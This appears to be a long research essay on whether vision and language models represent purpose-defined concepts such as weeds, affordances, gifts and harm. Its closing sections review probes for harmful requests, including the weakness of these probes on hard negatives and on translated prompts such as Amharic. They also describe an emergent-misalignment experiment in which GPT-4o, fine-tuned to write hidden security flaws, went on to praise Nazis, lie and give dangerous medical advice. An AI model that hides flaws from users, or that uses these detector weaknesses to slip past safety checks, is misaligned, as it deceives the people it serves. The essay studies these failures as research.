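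Testing this would take two pairs of fields. Each pair would have a beet field with volunteer potatoes and a potato field with stray beets. Researchers would photograph both fields in a pair with the same camera, in the same weather and at the same stage of growth. The second pair would differ from the first in light and soil. Researchers could then train a detector on one of the four fields and test it on the others, where the purpose, the appearance, or both would be different.

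### The earwig on the apple tree

The European earwig eats aphids, so many apple growers are glad to have it in their trees. In apricot and peach orchards it chews holes in the ripening fruit, and growers try to keep it out. The insect looks the same in both places. A photograph that shows the fruit gives a good cue to whether the earwig is a pest, but a photograph of one on a sticky trap gives none. Even the kind of tree isn't always enough to tell whether it is a pest, because an earwig that eats aphids on a peach tree in spring may damage the fruit in summer.

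The definition of a pest in US pesticide law allows a species to be a pest in one setting but not in another. A classifier that chooses from a list of species doesn't make that judgement, because whoever wrote the list has already decided which species count as pests. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025) tests models that take both images and text. One of its prompts for pests, diseases and damage names the kind of plant in the picture and asks the model to choose from a list of categories for that plant or answer "None of the above". If a list for peaches included earwigs and a list for apples did not, a model could give the right answer for both orchards by recognising the insect, without any information about what earwigs do to peaches.

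For the same reason, a high score on such a test wouldn't show that a model has the concept *pest*. A better test would leave earwigs on both lists, describe the orchard and the time of year, and require the model to judge whether the grower should do anything about them.

### Telling a model what the farmer grows

Models that accept text can take the goal g as direct input, which a camera alone cannot supply. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) partly does this by letting a user type the names of the species to look for, which the model then marks in the image. The user could ask for kochia, Palmer amaranth and volunteer maize in a Nebraska beet field, then for a different set of weeds in a Wyoming bean field, without retraining the model. The paper also reports that general-purpose models can describe many weeds but typically fail to connect their names with the features that identify them, such as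 leaf shape and edges.

The user still has to turn the purpose into a list of species, so *WeedExpert-R1* doesn't test whether a model can do this itself. The 2025 study doesn't test this either, since its question about weeds is only which plant or weed species is in the picture. Neither shows whether a current model would answer correctly if told only what the farmer was growing.

That would be easy to test. A researcher could show a model one photograph of a young potato plant beside a young beet and ask which the farmer should pull up. In one prompt, the farmer would be growing beets, and in the other, potatoes. The model would get a point only for answering both correctly, so a model that always chose the potato would score zero despite being right half the time. The researcher should also ask the model to name the two plants, because a model that confuses them could fail even if it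 understood the farmer's purpose.

Current models would probably pass the simplest version of the test if they recognised the plants, because plenty of text explains that volunteer potatoes are weeds among beets. Barley would be harder. Given only that the farmer is growing beets, a model could reasonably call the barley a weed. If the prompt adds that the soil is sandy and the field windy, the model could infer that the farmer may have sown the barley to shelter the young beets, and recommend leaving it until they are bigger.

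## Whether models represent what things are for

To infer that a farmer sowed barley among her beets as shelter, a model has to represent what a row of barley can do, which the barley's appearance doesn't show. Psychologists use James Gibson's term *affordance* for an action that an object or scene makes possible for someone. A chair affords sitting, and so does a tree stump of the right height. A staircase affords climbing to most adults, but not to someone in a wheelchair.

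Affordances, the actions an object makes possible, are a useful test because an object's appearance can be a poor guide to them. People can sit on a stump or a chair, though the two look nothing alike. A trowel looks a lot like a kitchen turner, but it is used to dig holes, not flip pancakes. A system that sorted by appearance would group the stump with logs and the trowel with the turner.

Whether an object affords an action depends on the object and on the body of whoever would act. A stump affords sitting even when nobody is tired. A purpose-defined concept also depends on a goal, so a system could represent every affordance in a beet field and still not tell the weeds from the crop. But it would have little chance of picking things to suit a goal if it didn't represent what can be done with them. A test of affordances can therefore give evidence that a system lacks purpose-defined concepts,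 but it can't show on its own that the system has them.

### Lakes, pools and footpaths

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik, Groen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and neural networks represent ways of moving through a place. People looked at photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and marked which of six actions each one allowed: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing. The researchers also scanned people's brains while they looked at such scenes, and ran the photographs through many neural networks.

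The team compared the three using representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require matching a brain area's responses to particular units in a network. For every pair of photographs, the analysis measures how differently people annotated them and how differently the network responded to them. It then correlates the two lists of distances. A lake and an indoor swimming pool should be close together in a system that groups scenes by how people can move through them, and far apart in one that groups scenes by the objects they contain.

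People's annotations fell into distinct clusters that varied along at least three dimensions. Activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes also reflected these clusters. The match held independently of the objects, surface materials and type of scene, which could otherwise have explained it, since places to swim, for example, all contain water. It also held regardless of the task people were doing in the scanner.

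The networks had learned to classify objects or scenes, or to do other visual tasks. Their activity matched people's groupings by affordance less well than people's groupings by object. Training networks directly on affordance labels, or using language embeddings centred on affordances, improved the match with people's annotations, but no model fully captured them. The University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) adds that GPT-4 also did worse than people. It quotes Groen's explanation that people connect what they see to their experience of a physical world, whereas AI models "only exist in a computer".

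That explanation may be right, but the study doesn't test it. Training on labels brought the networks closer to people even though none of the networks had a body, so at least part of the gap came from what the networks had learned to do.

A network may also contain the information even when the match is weak. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, of which five respond to whether a person could swim in the scene and the rest respond to objects, colours and textures. The distance between two photographs will depend almost entirely on the other 995 units, so the correlation with people's groupings will be low. A linear probe could still use the five units to identify the scenes where a person could swim.

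### Handles, hands and directions

In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) used probes of this kind to mark the regions of a pictured tool that afforded each of seven actions. Models that had done well on earlier tests of three-dimensional shape tended to do well here too. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, improved considerably when the probe also received estimates of depth and of the direction each surface faced. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, gained little from these estimates, presumably because its representations already contained that information.

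This suggests that much of what an object can be used for depends on its shape. A blade cuts because it is thin and hard, and at least the thinness is visible in a picture. *Can cut* is therefore much easier to learn from pictures than *weed*, since a plant's appearance doesn't show whether the grower wants it.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how the DINO models represent a part. They took the activity for a patch of a mug's handle and looked for similar activity elsewhere. In pictures that showed only ring-like shapes, every ring matched, whatever it was made of. In pictures of whole objects, rings that did not belong to a cup matched much less. So the representation depends on the part's shape and on the object it belongs to, neither of which is its function. A better test for function would use an unfamiliar jug whose handle isn't a ring.

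Zhang and colleagues found information related to how objects are used in Flux, a model that generates and edits images. When Flux receives an instruction such as "add a hand to hold the knife", each word draws more heavily on some regions of the image than on others. The regions linked to the verb were mostly places where a hand would plausibly go, even when Flux failed to draw the hand. Zhang and colleagues combined maps of these regions with DINOv3's division of objects into parts and compared the result with regions that people had marked. The combination had an error score of 1.49 (lower is better), compared with 1.83 for Flux's maps alone and 1.41 for LOCATE, a system trained on pictures of people using objects.

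Flux presumably learned where hands go from pictures of people holding things, so its maps record what people usually do with an object. That is a cue to the object's purpose, but how someone holds it can also depend on their goal. Someone slicing bread holds a knife by the handle, while someone passing it politely to a friend may hold it by the back of the blade. If Flux's map changed when only the reason for holding the knife changed, that would be much better evidence that the model represents what the grip is for.

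A system called A4D offers a more direct way to see whether a vision model's activity contains affordances. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, built it on CLIP for use in robots. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into vectors in one space. For an affordance such as *movable*, let z₁ be the vector for a description of it, z₀ the vector for a description of its opposite, and u = z₁ − z₀ the direction from one to the other. A picture with vector z then gets the score

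λ = (z − z₀) · u / ‖u‖²

which is 0 at "not movable" and 1 at "movable". A4D answers yes if λ is above one half. Siva and colleagues trained CLIP further on labelled pictures so that the pictures lined up better with these directions, then tested it on objects and affordances that were or weren't in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

| System | Trained affordances, familiar objects | Trained affordances, new objects | New affordances, familiar objects | New affordances, new objects |
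|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 48.1 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| A4D | 94.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| A4D, image side of CLIP left unchanged | 96.2 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4, medium setting | 78.9 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 82.5 |

The third row shows that CLIP's image vectors contain information about affordances, despite its poor results without further training. In that version, training changed only how CLIP encodes the descriptions, so the image vectors stayed the same. The score λ is a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, which makes this version a linear probe on CLIP's original image vectors. It reached 96 percent on familiar objects and 84 percent on new kinds of object, so it hadn't just memorised which objects were movable. Before this training, CLIP's encoding of the phrase "movable" pointed in the wrong direction for reading that information from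 the image vectors.

A4D did much worse on new affordances. It had learned directions for a short list of actions, and a new action needs its own direction. Siva and colleagues report that about 16 labelled examples raised accuracy on a new affordance from about 70 percent to over 92 percent. Labelling that many is practical for a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but people make up new uses for things all the time and don't need 16 examples of each.

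GPT-5.4 seems to do better on the new affordances, which were new only to A4D. This result may not mean much, because the right answers for those affordances may have been mostly the same.

ViLT, an older model, correctly answered 18.2 percent of the yes-or-no questions about new affordances of familiar objects. Reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 81.8 percent, not far below GPT-5.4's 85.4. If ViLT gave nearly the same answer every time, a system could score about as well as GPT-5.4 by always giving the opposite answer.

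### One function in many homes

People in different places use very different things for the same job. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sleeping, for which people may use a Western bed, a Nepali charpai or a Malawian straw mat. The paper uses Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries that also records each household's income. Photographs there are labelled by household topic, so a picture of a straw mat may carry the label "bed". The resulting atlas links 288 kinds of object to 46 functions and gives a published source, usually an ethnographic one, for each pairing.

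They also tested whether CLIP finds the right pictures more evenly when the search describes a function. For each topic, they ranked all the photographs twice, first by how well CLIP matched them to the label, such as "bed", and then to a description, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". For each ranking, they counted how many of the top N photographs belonged to the topic, where N was the total number of photographs in that topic.

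With plain labels, CLIP did better on pictures from richer homes. Descriptions of function narrowed this gap by a median of 6 percentage points and found stoves and couches that the labels had missed. However, the descriptions found fewer of the right pictures overall, so some of the narrowing may have come from worse results for richer homes. Combining a label with a description, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better for poorer homes and slightly worse for richer ones.

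A CLIP search for an object that cleans dishes and utensils returned dishes and utensils. A search for something people clean themselves with, which should have found toilet paper, returned equipment for cleaning toilets. Nwatu and colleagues attribute these errors to CLIP's tendency to match individual nouns instead of the whole phrase. A description of a function often names the thing acted on, so a model that matches nouns will return a dirty plate instead of a sponge.

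The atlas also contains objects with more than one function. Charcoal is fuel for cooking in a photograph from Togo and is used to clean teeth in one from Malawi. A model can't get both right by giving charcoal a fixed score based on its appearance. It would have to use the rest of the scene, or be told what the household wanted the charcoal for.

### What to do with a washing machine

Models that take both pictures and text can answer questions about use directly, but in mid-2025 their answers looked poor. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) asked 17 models for the affordances of 115 kinds of household object. The best model, Llama 4 Scout, named at least one correct affordance in 40.9 percent of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5 percent. When an answer had to include all the correct affordances, almost every score was close to zero.

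The models were probably better than these numbers suggest. A single annotator chose the correct answers, which were the three most common affordances of each kind of object. For a chair, they were sitting, climbing and putting things on it. A model that answered with sitting, climbing and propping a door shut would fail the strict test, even though a chair can be used for all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on every picture taken from a robot's viewpoint but 66.7 percent on luggage. This looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than with its grasp of what things are for.

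*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tests where such failures come from. In an earlier evaluation, eight models were much better at choosing an action when the prompt named the part to act on. This could mean that the models had trouble finding the part, or that they used its name to guess the action without needing the picture.

Sattigeri showed GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 pictures of 19 objects with moving parts and varied what the prompt revealed. Always answering with the most common action would be right for 10 of the 19, or 53 percent. When the prompt gave the location of the part but not its name, the models scored 26, 26 and 53 percent. They could repeat the location almost perfectly, so they hadn't ignored it. When the prompt gave the name but not the location, they scored 74, 68 and 68 percent.

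In this set, parts with the same name always took the same action, so the name alone determined the answer. Sattigeri therefore repeated the test without pictures. Given only the name, GPT-5 got 17 objects right, compared with 13 when it could also see the object. When the prompt gave both name and location, removing the picture lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 16 to 9. With 19 objects and one answer to each prompt, neither change is very reliable, but GPT-5 clearly doesn't need to see how a door is hinged to score this well.

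Another part of *GroundBench* comes close to the ideal test for a purpose-defined concept, which keeps the item the same and changes only the goal. Sattigeri asked about a different part of the same object in the same picture, choosing parts that call for different actions. For example, the first question might be about a washing machine's button and the second about its door. Across 74 such pairs, the three models gave the action for the new part 66, 84 and 86 percent of the time. They rarely repeated the original action, so they weren't just giving each object's usual one.

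GPT-5 failed all nine pairs in which the answer should have changed from pushing to lifting. In five of them, it kept the answer that was right for the original part. But it rarely answered "lift" anywhere in the experiment, so it may simply have avoided that label.

The prompts still named the part, and the word "door" suggests pulling even without a picture. Sattigeri considered giving the models an explicit goal, such as turning a camera on, but left this for later work. For the washing machine, one prompt could ask how to start the wash and another how to get the wet clothes out. The model would then have to infer the part from the goal and the action from the part, without the wording revealing either.

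Some functions depend on how one object is connected to another, so even a perfect description of the object alone wouldn't reveal them. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) includes video-based questions that require a model to match a remote control with the right television, though the two often never appear in the same frame. Two almost identical remotes may work different televisions. The model has to use cues such as the brand or where each device is in the home.

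GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model in these studies, and companies have released considerably stronger models since. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which shortcuts to look for than for judging what the best models could do in late 2026.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

Text-only models have no access to shape, so they can be used to test whether language alone conveys what things can do. The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson argued in 2000 that it doesn't. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes Glenberg and Robertson's experiment, in which people judged sentences about someone drying his feet with a towel, a shirt or a pair of glasses. People could tell that the shirt would work and the glasses wouldn't, even though neither is a usual way to dry one's feet. Latent Semantic Analysis, a method that represents words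 by the texts they occur in, did not distinguish between the two.

Later word vectors did contain some information about use. In 2018 Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens trained classifiers on them to identify words for things with a given property. Their results, which they described as preliminary, indicated that the vectors captured properties that matter for how people interact with things, such as being dangerous, but not perceptual ones such as colour. We would expect this if writers mostly mention what matters for their purposes, such as the danger of tigers rather than their colour.

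In 2022 Jones and colleagues gave Glenberg and Robertson's sentences to language models. GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference between the shirt and the glasses, though less so than people, while the older models BERT and RoBERTa were not. GPT-3 had learned only from text, so its result is evidence against the view that learning affordances requires a body.

In 2023 Yiu and colleagues ran a harder test of the same ability, asking whether to use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Most people and most texts associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the one that works. Adults chose correctly 95.7 percent of the time, children 85.2 percent, GPT-4 75.9 percent and GPT-3.5 58.9 percent. Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between adults and children was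 larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, and that nobody concludes from it that children lack the ability.

One study tested people and language models on 20 problems about choosing a substitute for a missing tool. For example, a saucepan is a better choice than a screwdriver for hammering in a nail. The problems were newly written, so they could not have appeared in the models' training data, and each had two tempting wrong answers. A hundred people averaged about 86 percent correct. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower than people when it had to answer immediately, but 85 percent when the prompt told it to evaluate each object before choosing. With five more objects to choose from, people and models both did worse, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance.

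These problems are good hard negatives because a model relying on which words occur together would choose the screwdriver. But they still name the objects, and much text describes saucepans as heavy and flat-bottomed. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the names. In its version of Twenty Questions, a model sees a list of eight actions, only one of which can be done with a hidden object. It asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, then picks an action. Random guessing would succeed in 12.5 percent of games.

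People won 64.2 percent of their games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, won 45.9 percent, and GPT-5 won 35.5 percent. When Jiang and colleagues just named the object and asked which action it made possible, the models they tested got between 54.6 and 75.6 percent right. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on remembered links between objects and uses.

Another possible reason for the gap is that the game also tests how well a model asks questions. The models' questions stopped narrowing down the options after about the fifth turn. Even a program that always chose the question expected to narrow them the most won only 51.2 percent of its games. A fairer comparison would give the model a full list of the object's properties without its name, so that it only had to work out the use.

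The models seem to have used the properties they discovered. In the games they won, the four models that Jiang and colleagues checked could name the hidden object less than 10 percent of the time, so they usually weren't identifying a knife and then recalling that knives cut. In 30 further games, the researchers changed an object's properties so that a different action became correct, for example by making a bladed tool soft and flexible. Four models did about as well as before or better on average, and seldom chose the action that would have suited the normal object. They did best where a single property was enough, such as for conducting heat. They nearly always failed to tell whether something sinks in water, which depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water.

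Jiang and colleagues left out any affordance that depends on context, and their example is whether something can be a gift. That was reasonable for a test of physical reasoning, but it means the test omits the kind of category that depends most on people's purposes. Whether something makes a good gift depends on who is getting it and what they like.

### Good examples of a gift

*Gifts* is a goal-derived category, like *foods to eat on a diet*, and people judge examples of such categories by how close they come to an ideal. Research on whether language models agree with people about good and bad examples has focused mostly on ordinary categories. For example, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) used ratings Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, for which 209 English speakers judged 565 items in ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and tools.

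The method relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. If the model treats robins as better birds than penguins, then

P("is a bird" | "a robin") > P("is a bird" | "a penguin")

The study measures the probability of the same words on both sides of each comparison, so a rare item doesn't get a low score merely because the model assigns its name a low probability. The models are now several generations old, and their scores agreed only modestly with people's judgments.

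No published study seems to do the same for goal-derived categories. The tool problems come closest, since *things that will hammer in a nail* is a category made up to serve a goal, and GPT-4o could pick out a member of it. But each problem had only one suitable object among several unsuitable ones, so the results don't show whether a model ranks a saucepan above a shoe for hammering, or why.

Current chatbots can give a sensible list of birthday presents, so models can produce members of categories defined by a purpose. The list might reflect what would please the recipient or just what people often recommend. To tell which, a researcher could describe a man who has given up drinking and collects old maps, and ask the model to rank ten presents, including a popular whisky and an obscure atlas. She could then describe a whisky lover who is moving to a tiny flat and wants no more books, and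 check whether the whisky and the atlas swap places in the ranking.

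## Whether language models represent harm or the words that go with it

The same sentence can suit one person and harm another. "Have a glass of wine with dinner, it will help you relax" is friendly advice to most adults but dangerous to a recovering alcoholic. So a language model that represents harm has to represent more than wording. Researchers have used probes to look for such a representation, and some experiments on training are also relevant.

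### Harm as a comparison

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Let a be the action, ā a default action such as giving no treatment, Y the outcome that each would lead to, and U how good an outcome is for the person. The expected harm of a is

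Σ P(Y_ā = y\*, Y_a = y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. Each pair describes someone who would get y\* under the default and y under the action, and the maximum ensures that only losses count.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. But the first saves 30 people who would have died and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. The expected harm is zero for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. This difference can't be calculated from survival rates alone, because nobody observes the same patient with and without treatment.

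A later paper, *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025), discusses an "interventionist" definition based on utility across a whole population instead of individual outcomes. By that standard, the two treatments would presumably be equally good. The definitions differ on whose losses to count separately, but both require a measure of how good the outcomes are for people and something to compare them with.

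Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. In their example, a customer who decides not to tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The customer does the same thing in both places, and the waiter would have liked the money in both.

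Beckers and colleagues don't use a default action because doing so can miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. They accept that people will disagree about the right default in some cases, such as when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, and they see it as an advantage that their definition shows where the disagreement lies.

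In the notation C(x, k, g), x is the message or act, k includes what would have happened otherwise, and g is the interests of the person affected. The wording supplies only x, but it often contains good cues to k and g. For example, people who ask how to poison a neighbour are hardly ever acting in the neighbour's interests. A probe can score well by using these cues, as a weed detector can by using crop rows.

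Most probing studies also test for something slightly different from harm. They use requests that nobody has acted on yet, with labels that record whether an assistant ought to help. The concepts *request that an assistant should refuse* and *request that would lead to harm* overlap a good deal, but a model could learn either one without the other.

### Separating harm from refusal

Harmful requests are very easy to tell from harmless ones on ordinary test sets. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe to distinguish a standard collection of harmful requests from a collection of everyday instructions. On English prompts, it had an AUC of 1.000. However, the two collections differ in much more than harm. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUC of 0.688.

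A high score also doesn't show whether the probe has detected harmfulness or the model's preparation to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the two are distinct in several open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In a chat model, the software adds a few tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the end of the request and at the last of these added tokens.

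The model's states at the end of the request tended to group by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered lay near harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay near harmless ones it answered. At the end of the whole input, the states grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The signal for harmfulness also changed little after further training made a model comply with harmful requests.

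Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the model's average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones. They added the difference, a harmfulness direction, to the model's state while it processed a harmless request, and the model began to refuse. It also refused when they added a refusal direction computed in a similar way, so this result alone doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

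So the harmfulness direction affects what the model says about harm, and not merely by making refusals more likely. But a direction that stood for *sounds harmful* would have the same effect, because a model in that state would also answer "Certainly". The researchers add in a LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the harmfulness direction may vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. We would expect this variation if the model represented different kinds of damage to different interests, but also if the direction depended on vocabulary, since people use different words for fraud and for poison.

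### Bombs and bread

*False Sense of Security*, which found that probes for harmful requests did badly on data from new sources, also investigated what those probes had learned. It first compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from single words or short sequences of words without using a language model. The classifier was more than 95 percent accurate on most combinations of datasets, nearly as good as the probes.

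They then asked GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been at least 98 percent accurate on the originals classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests to remove the form of the originals, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently learned what harmful requests in these datasets usually look like as text.

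They had also learned to respond to individual words. In a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), they wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent as harmful.

These results show what the probes relied on, but not what the models represent. Form and harm went together in the training data, as animal and background did with the huskies and wolves. A probe could therefore separate the two classes by either one, and nothing in the training favoured harm over form.

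### Alarming words in harmless questions

XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, supplies hard negatives by using the same alarming words in both classes. A well-calibrated model should answer 250 of the prompts, which include questions like the one about the Python process, and refuse the other 200, which include questions like "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest for four language models. Each probe's test questions came from types it had not seen in training, so a probe trained on questions about killing processes might be tested on questions about historical events.

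The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of letters, had an AUC of 0.73. The models' internal states therefore contained information about these questions that simple statistics of spelling and vocabulary do not capture. These were base models, pre-trained but not yet taught to refuse anything, so what the probes detected must have come largely from learning to predict text.

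The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. The probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the text classifier's was 0.64. With the default cut-off, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 percent of everyday instructions, but also 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

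The largest of the four models had the biggest advantage over the text classifier on both sets, at about 0.20. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models' representations of harm could plausibly depend less on vocabulary. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what is harmful.

### The same request in Amharic

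Hard negatives keep the wording similar but change the harm, while translation changes the wording and keeps the harm. Instructions for making a poison are as dangerous in Amharic as in English. Balani and Panda combined the two tests. They trained a probe on a model's responses to English prompts, then applied it without further training to translations of those prompts into nine languages.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models tested, the AUC with easy negatives was at least 0.977 in every language. With the XSTest prompts, it was still 0.997 in English and 0.993 in French, but it fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed almost the same pattern.

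Bad translation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how well they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but when the researchers switched to hard negatives, performance fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The model also splits words in some languages into many more tokens, which may weaken the signal, but nine languages aren't enough to separate this effect from that of how much text the model learned from in each language.

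The English score of 0.997 looks much better than anything Tsatsos found on the same questions, probably partly because Balani and Panda split the English prompts at random. A probe tested on one harmless question about "killing" a program could have trained on several others. Tsatsos held out whole types of question for testing. A probe can do well on a random split by learning that each type is safe or unsafe, without learning what harm is.

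The high scores in French call for similar caution, because the probe was trained on the English originals of the prompts it classified. The scores show that the model represents a French question much as it represents the same question in English, so the probe doesn't simply depend on English spelling. They don't show that it would recognise a new kind of harm in French. The low scores in Amharic are easier to interpret. Whatever the probe detected in English, the model did not reliably represent it the same way in Amharic.

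Balani and Panda also cite a stricter test by Schwarz, who matched benign prompts to harmful ones in both topic and form. A simple probe based on the difference between the average states for harmful and benign prompts had an AUC of at least 0.996 when the two sets came from unrelated sources, but 0.59 to 0.69 on the matched pairs.

### Posts about self-harm

Harm and its vocabulary can also occur separately in text other than chatbot requests. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four small models to recognise social-media posts about self-harm. The best probes for each model had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 on one dataset but only 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which contains more figurative language and subtler negatives.

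On the harder dataset, the probes tended to miss figurative posts, posts that alluded to popular culture, and posts about legal cases or the news. The false alarms were mostly posts by mental health campaigners, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A campaigner's post may share much of its vocabulary with a post by someone in danger, but its purpose is to help. The models' small size may partly explain these errors, since the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

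If the annotators counted a news report about self-harm as a positive example, they were labelling the topic rather than whether the writer was at risk. A probe that classified the report as negative would then be wrong about the topic, but that classification might be correct for the writer's risk.

### A poor probe or a poor representation

A linear probe can fail because the model doesn't represent harm, because it represents harm in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or because the probe learned something else from the training examples. Tsatsos's results partly favour the last explanation, since probes detected more than vocabulary once vocabulary no longer separated the classes. But 450 prompts of 18 types may be too few to separate harm from everything else the unsafe prompts have in common. Training on several sources of hard negatives and testing on another would show how much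 of the failure is due to the probe.

The text that models write is also evidence. GPT-4o could turn a question about bombs into one about bread while keeping the grammar, so it could identify which part of the sentence made it harmful. The probes in the same study failed to make this distinction, but they were applied to other models, and finding the dangerous noun in a short question isn't very hard. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), safety classifiers built from small language models that read the text had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996 for harmful responses, against 0.965 to 0.982 for probes on a larger model's internal states. A capable enough model could therefore recover from the text most of what those probes missed.

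Zhao and colleagues asked the models directly about harm, and the unsteered models generally answered "No" for harmless requests. If you ask a current chatbot whether killing a Python process hurts anyone, it will explain that a process is a running program. It can also explain why wine is a bad suggestion for someone who has stopped drinking. Probe scores from small open models are a poor guide to what current chatbots can distinguish, and a false alarm rate of 42 percent doesn't show that a model can't distinguish questions that merely sound alarming from dangerous ones.

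A correct answer still doesn't show that the model compares outcomes for a particular person. It may have learned only which things people usually call harmful, as an outsider might memorise which acts a community calls cruel. None of these probing studies runs the test that the definitions of harm require, which is to keep the message the same and change only who receives it.

A researcher could test this fairly simply by collecting thirty pieces of advice and describing, for each, one person it would help and one it would harm. For the suggestion about wine, one man might have had his last drink forty days ago, while the other opens a bottle with friends most weekends. The descriptions should avoid words like *alcoholic* and *allergic*, and give many different kinds of reasons. A probe would then have to rank the harmful pairing above the helpful one, and the researcher could also ask the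 model directly about the same pairs. If the model answered well but the probe did badly, the problem would be the probe or the place it was reading from. Comparing an untipped waiter in Ohio with one in Denmark would test whether the model uses the right default as well as the right interests.

### Insecure code and the purpose of the request

Training experiments offer another way to study the question. If a model groups things by whether they harm people, training it to do one kind of harm might make it more harmful in ways that look completely different. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

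*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which trained GPT-4o on examples where users asked for help with a programming task and the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, and it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

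In a second version of the data, users asked for the same insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. This comparison resembles the ideal hard negative, because the assistant's code x is the same in both versions and only the request changes. The two cases also differ under the definitions of harm, because a user who expects working code and receives a hidden flaw ends up worse off than she had reason to expect, while a teacher who asks for flawed code gets what she wanted.

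The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, which used 6,000 training examples, found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often misaligned answers occur, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions for their interesting answers.

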